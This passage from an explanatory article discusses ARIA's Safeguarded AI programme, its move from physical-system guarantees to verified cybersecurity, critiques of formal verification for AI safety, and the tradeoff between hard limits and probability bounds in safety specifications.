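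Doing nothing can also be too easy a standard. ARIA's intended applications include balancing an electricity grid, where doing nothing could cause a blackout, so a careless controller might look harmless by comparison. The decisions of a competent human operator would be a better default, but then the world model has to predict what the operator would have done.

Ammann also treats the acceptable level of risk as an open question. She wants methods that let the people affected deliberate about it, including ways to combine their preferences when these are only partly known.

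### ARIA's move to cybersecurity

ARIA originally planned to show that AI could control physical systems with quantitative guarantees. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, April 2025) announced that nine British teams would work on such guarantees.

The programme has since changed its plans. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so he no longer thought ARIA needed to train specialised ones. Ammann reports that the agency moved the £18 million for that work to mathematical tools. It also dropped a planned second round of physical applications, although the first-round projects could finish. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new cybersecurity projects with £22 million in funding. The programme is due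 to end in late 2027.

ARIA attributes these changes to the pace of AI progress, not to any difficulty in defining harm. But cybersecurity avoids much of that difficulty. Dalrymple's leading idea was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Engineers could specify that the firewall never lets an unauthorised message through, without defining the harm a blackout would cause people.

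There is good evidence that this kind of verification works. Ammann cites HACMS, an American military research programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, including attacks on a helicopter that carried people. She says the effort of writing such proofs has grown quickly with the size of the software, and she hopes AI can solve this problem.

ARIA still funds research on the mathematics of specifications. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams developing formal languages for world models, probabilistic specifications and proof certificates. A better language would let engineers state more kinds of harm precisely, but someone would still have to decide what counts as harm.

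### Can anyone model the harms that matter?

Dickson's main objection is that mathematical proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to check that its software was free of certain faults, but this proved nothing about the landing. He reports that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about 20 percent of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 percent.

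He also argues that the most serious AI threats are too complex to model. To predict precisely whether a new virus would harm people, he thinks scientists would have to simulate the virus and a whole human body over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Another talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, makes the same criticism and adds that verified software is useful but no substitute for work on AI safety.

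Misinformation may be even harder to model than a virus. Dickson points out that a real photograph can mislead people when someone posts it out of context. A developer can't know in advance who will see a chatbot's answer or what they will do with it, so it isn't clear whose mind the model should include.

One reader replied that Dickson was attacking a broader claim than the one advocates make. A DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain known pathogens needs to recognise their sequences, but it doesn't need a simulated human body. Injury limits partly support this reply, since setting a 63 mm limit on chest compression didn't require simulating every cell in the chest.

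A rule that blocks only a list of known pathogens doesn't cover new ones. A more conservative rule would allow only sequences that scientists already know to be harmless, but it would block a lot of legitimate research. Car engineers could choose a limit that was neither too loose nor too strict because they had data on which loads break ribs. Nobody can ethically collect the equivalent data by infecting people with new viruses.

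Advocates can also accept a small probability of failure. If each order carries a risk of at most one in a billion, a million orders carry a total risk of at most 0.1 percent, which might well be acceptable. Dickson thinks that even a 1 percent chance of producing a dangerous pathogen is much less interesting than a guarantee against it. He is right about 1 percent, because 100 orders that each carried that risk independently would have a 63 percent chance of at least one failure.

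But if there is a 1 percent chance that the model omits a way to trick the synthesizer into making a pathogen, the overall risk could be about 1 percent, however small the bound in the proof. Dickson's objection is therefore serious for probability bounds too, though it doesn't show that they are impossible.

### Hard limits and probability bounds

A specification can set a hard limit on a proxy, such as "the contact energy never exceeds T", or it can limit the probability of the harm itself. The two forms depend on different facts:

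| Fact | Hard limit on a proxy | Bound on the probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as harm | Needed to choose the limit, but not for the proof | Needed for the proof |
| How often each situation occurs | Not needed | Needed, or at least an upper bound |
| The worst that people and machines can do | Needed | Needed only if it affects the probability |
| How likely harm is at each value of the proxy | Needed to choose the limit, but not for the proof | Needed for the proof if it uses the proxy |
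| What would otherwise have happened | Not needed | Needed if the bound is relative to a default |

If a robot touches workers 1,000 times a year and each contact within its energy limit has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an injury, an engineer can promise only that the expected number of injuries is at most one a year.

If the engineer also knows that 990 of the contacts are so light that each has a one in a million chance of causing an injury, the expected number falls to about 0.011 a year, or one injury in roughly 90 years. This figure is much more useful, but it depends on how people behave. If a new task raises the number of hard contacts from 10 to 50, the expected number of injuries rises almost fivefold. The robot still meets its hard limit, but the old probability bound is wrong.

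A hard limit is therefore the safer choice for many robots when nobody knows how often contacts will happen. A probability bound makes more sense when some risk is unavoidable. For example, no dose limit can guarantee that nobody has an allergic reaction to a drug, but a trial can estimate how many people will.

A specification could set a hard limit on how often a chatbot agrees with delusional statements, but no risk curve yet links that agreement to the probability of psychosis. A bound on the probability of the chatbot making someone psychotic would also require estimates of how many users are vulnerable and how many of them would have become ill without it.
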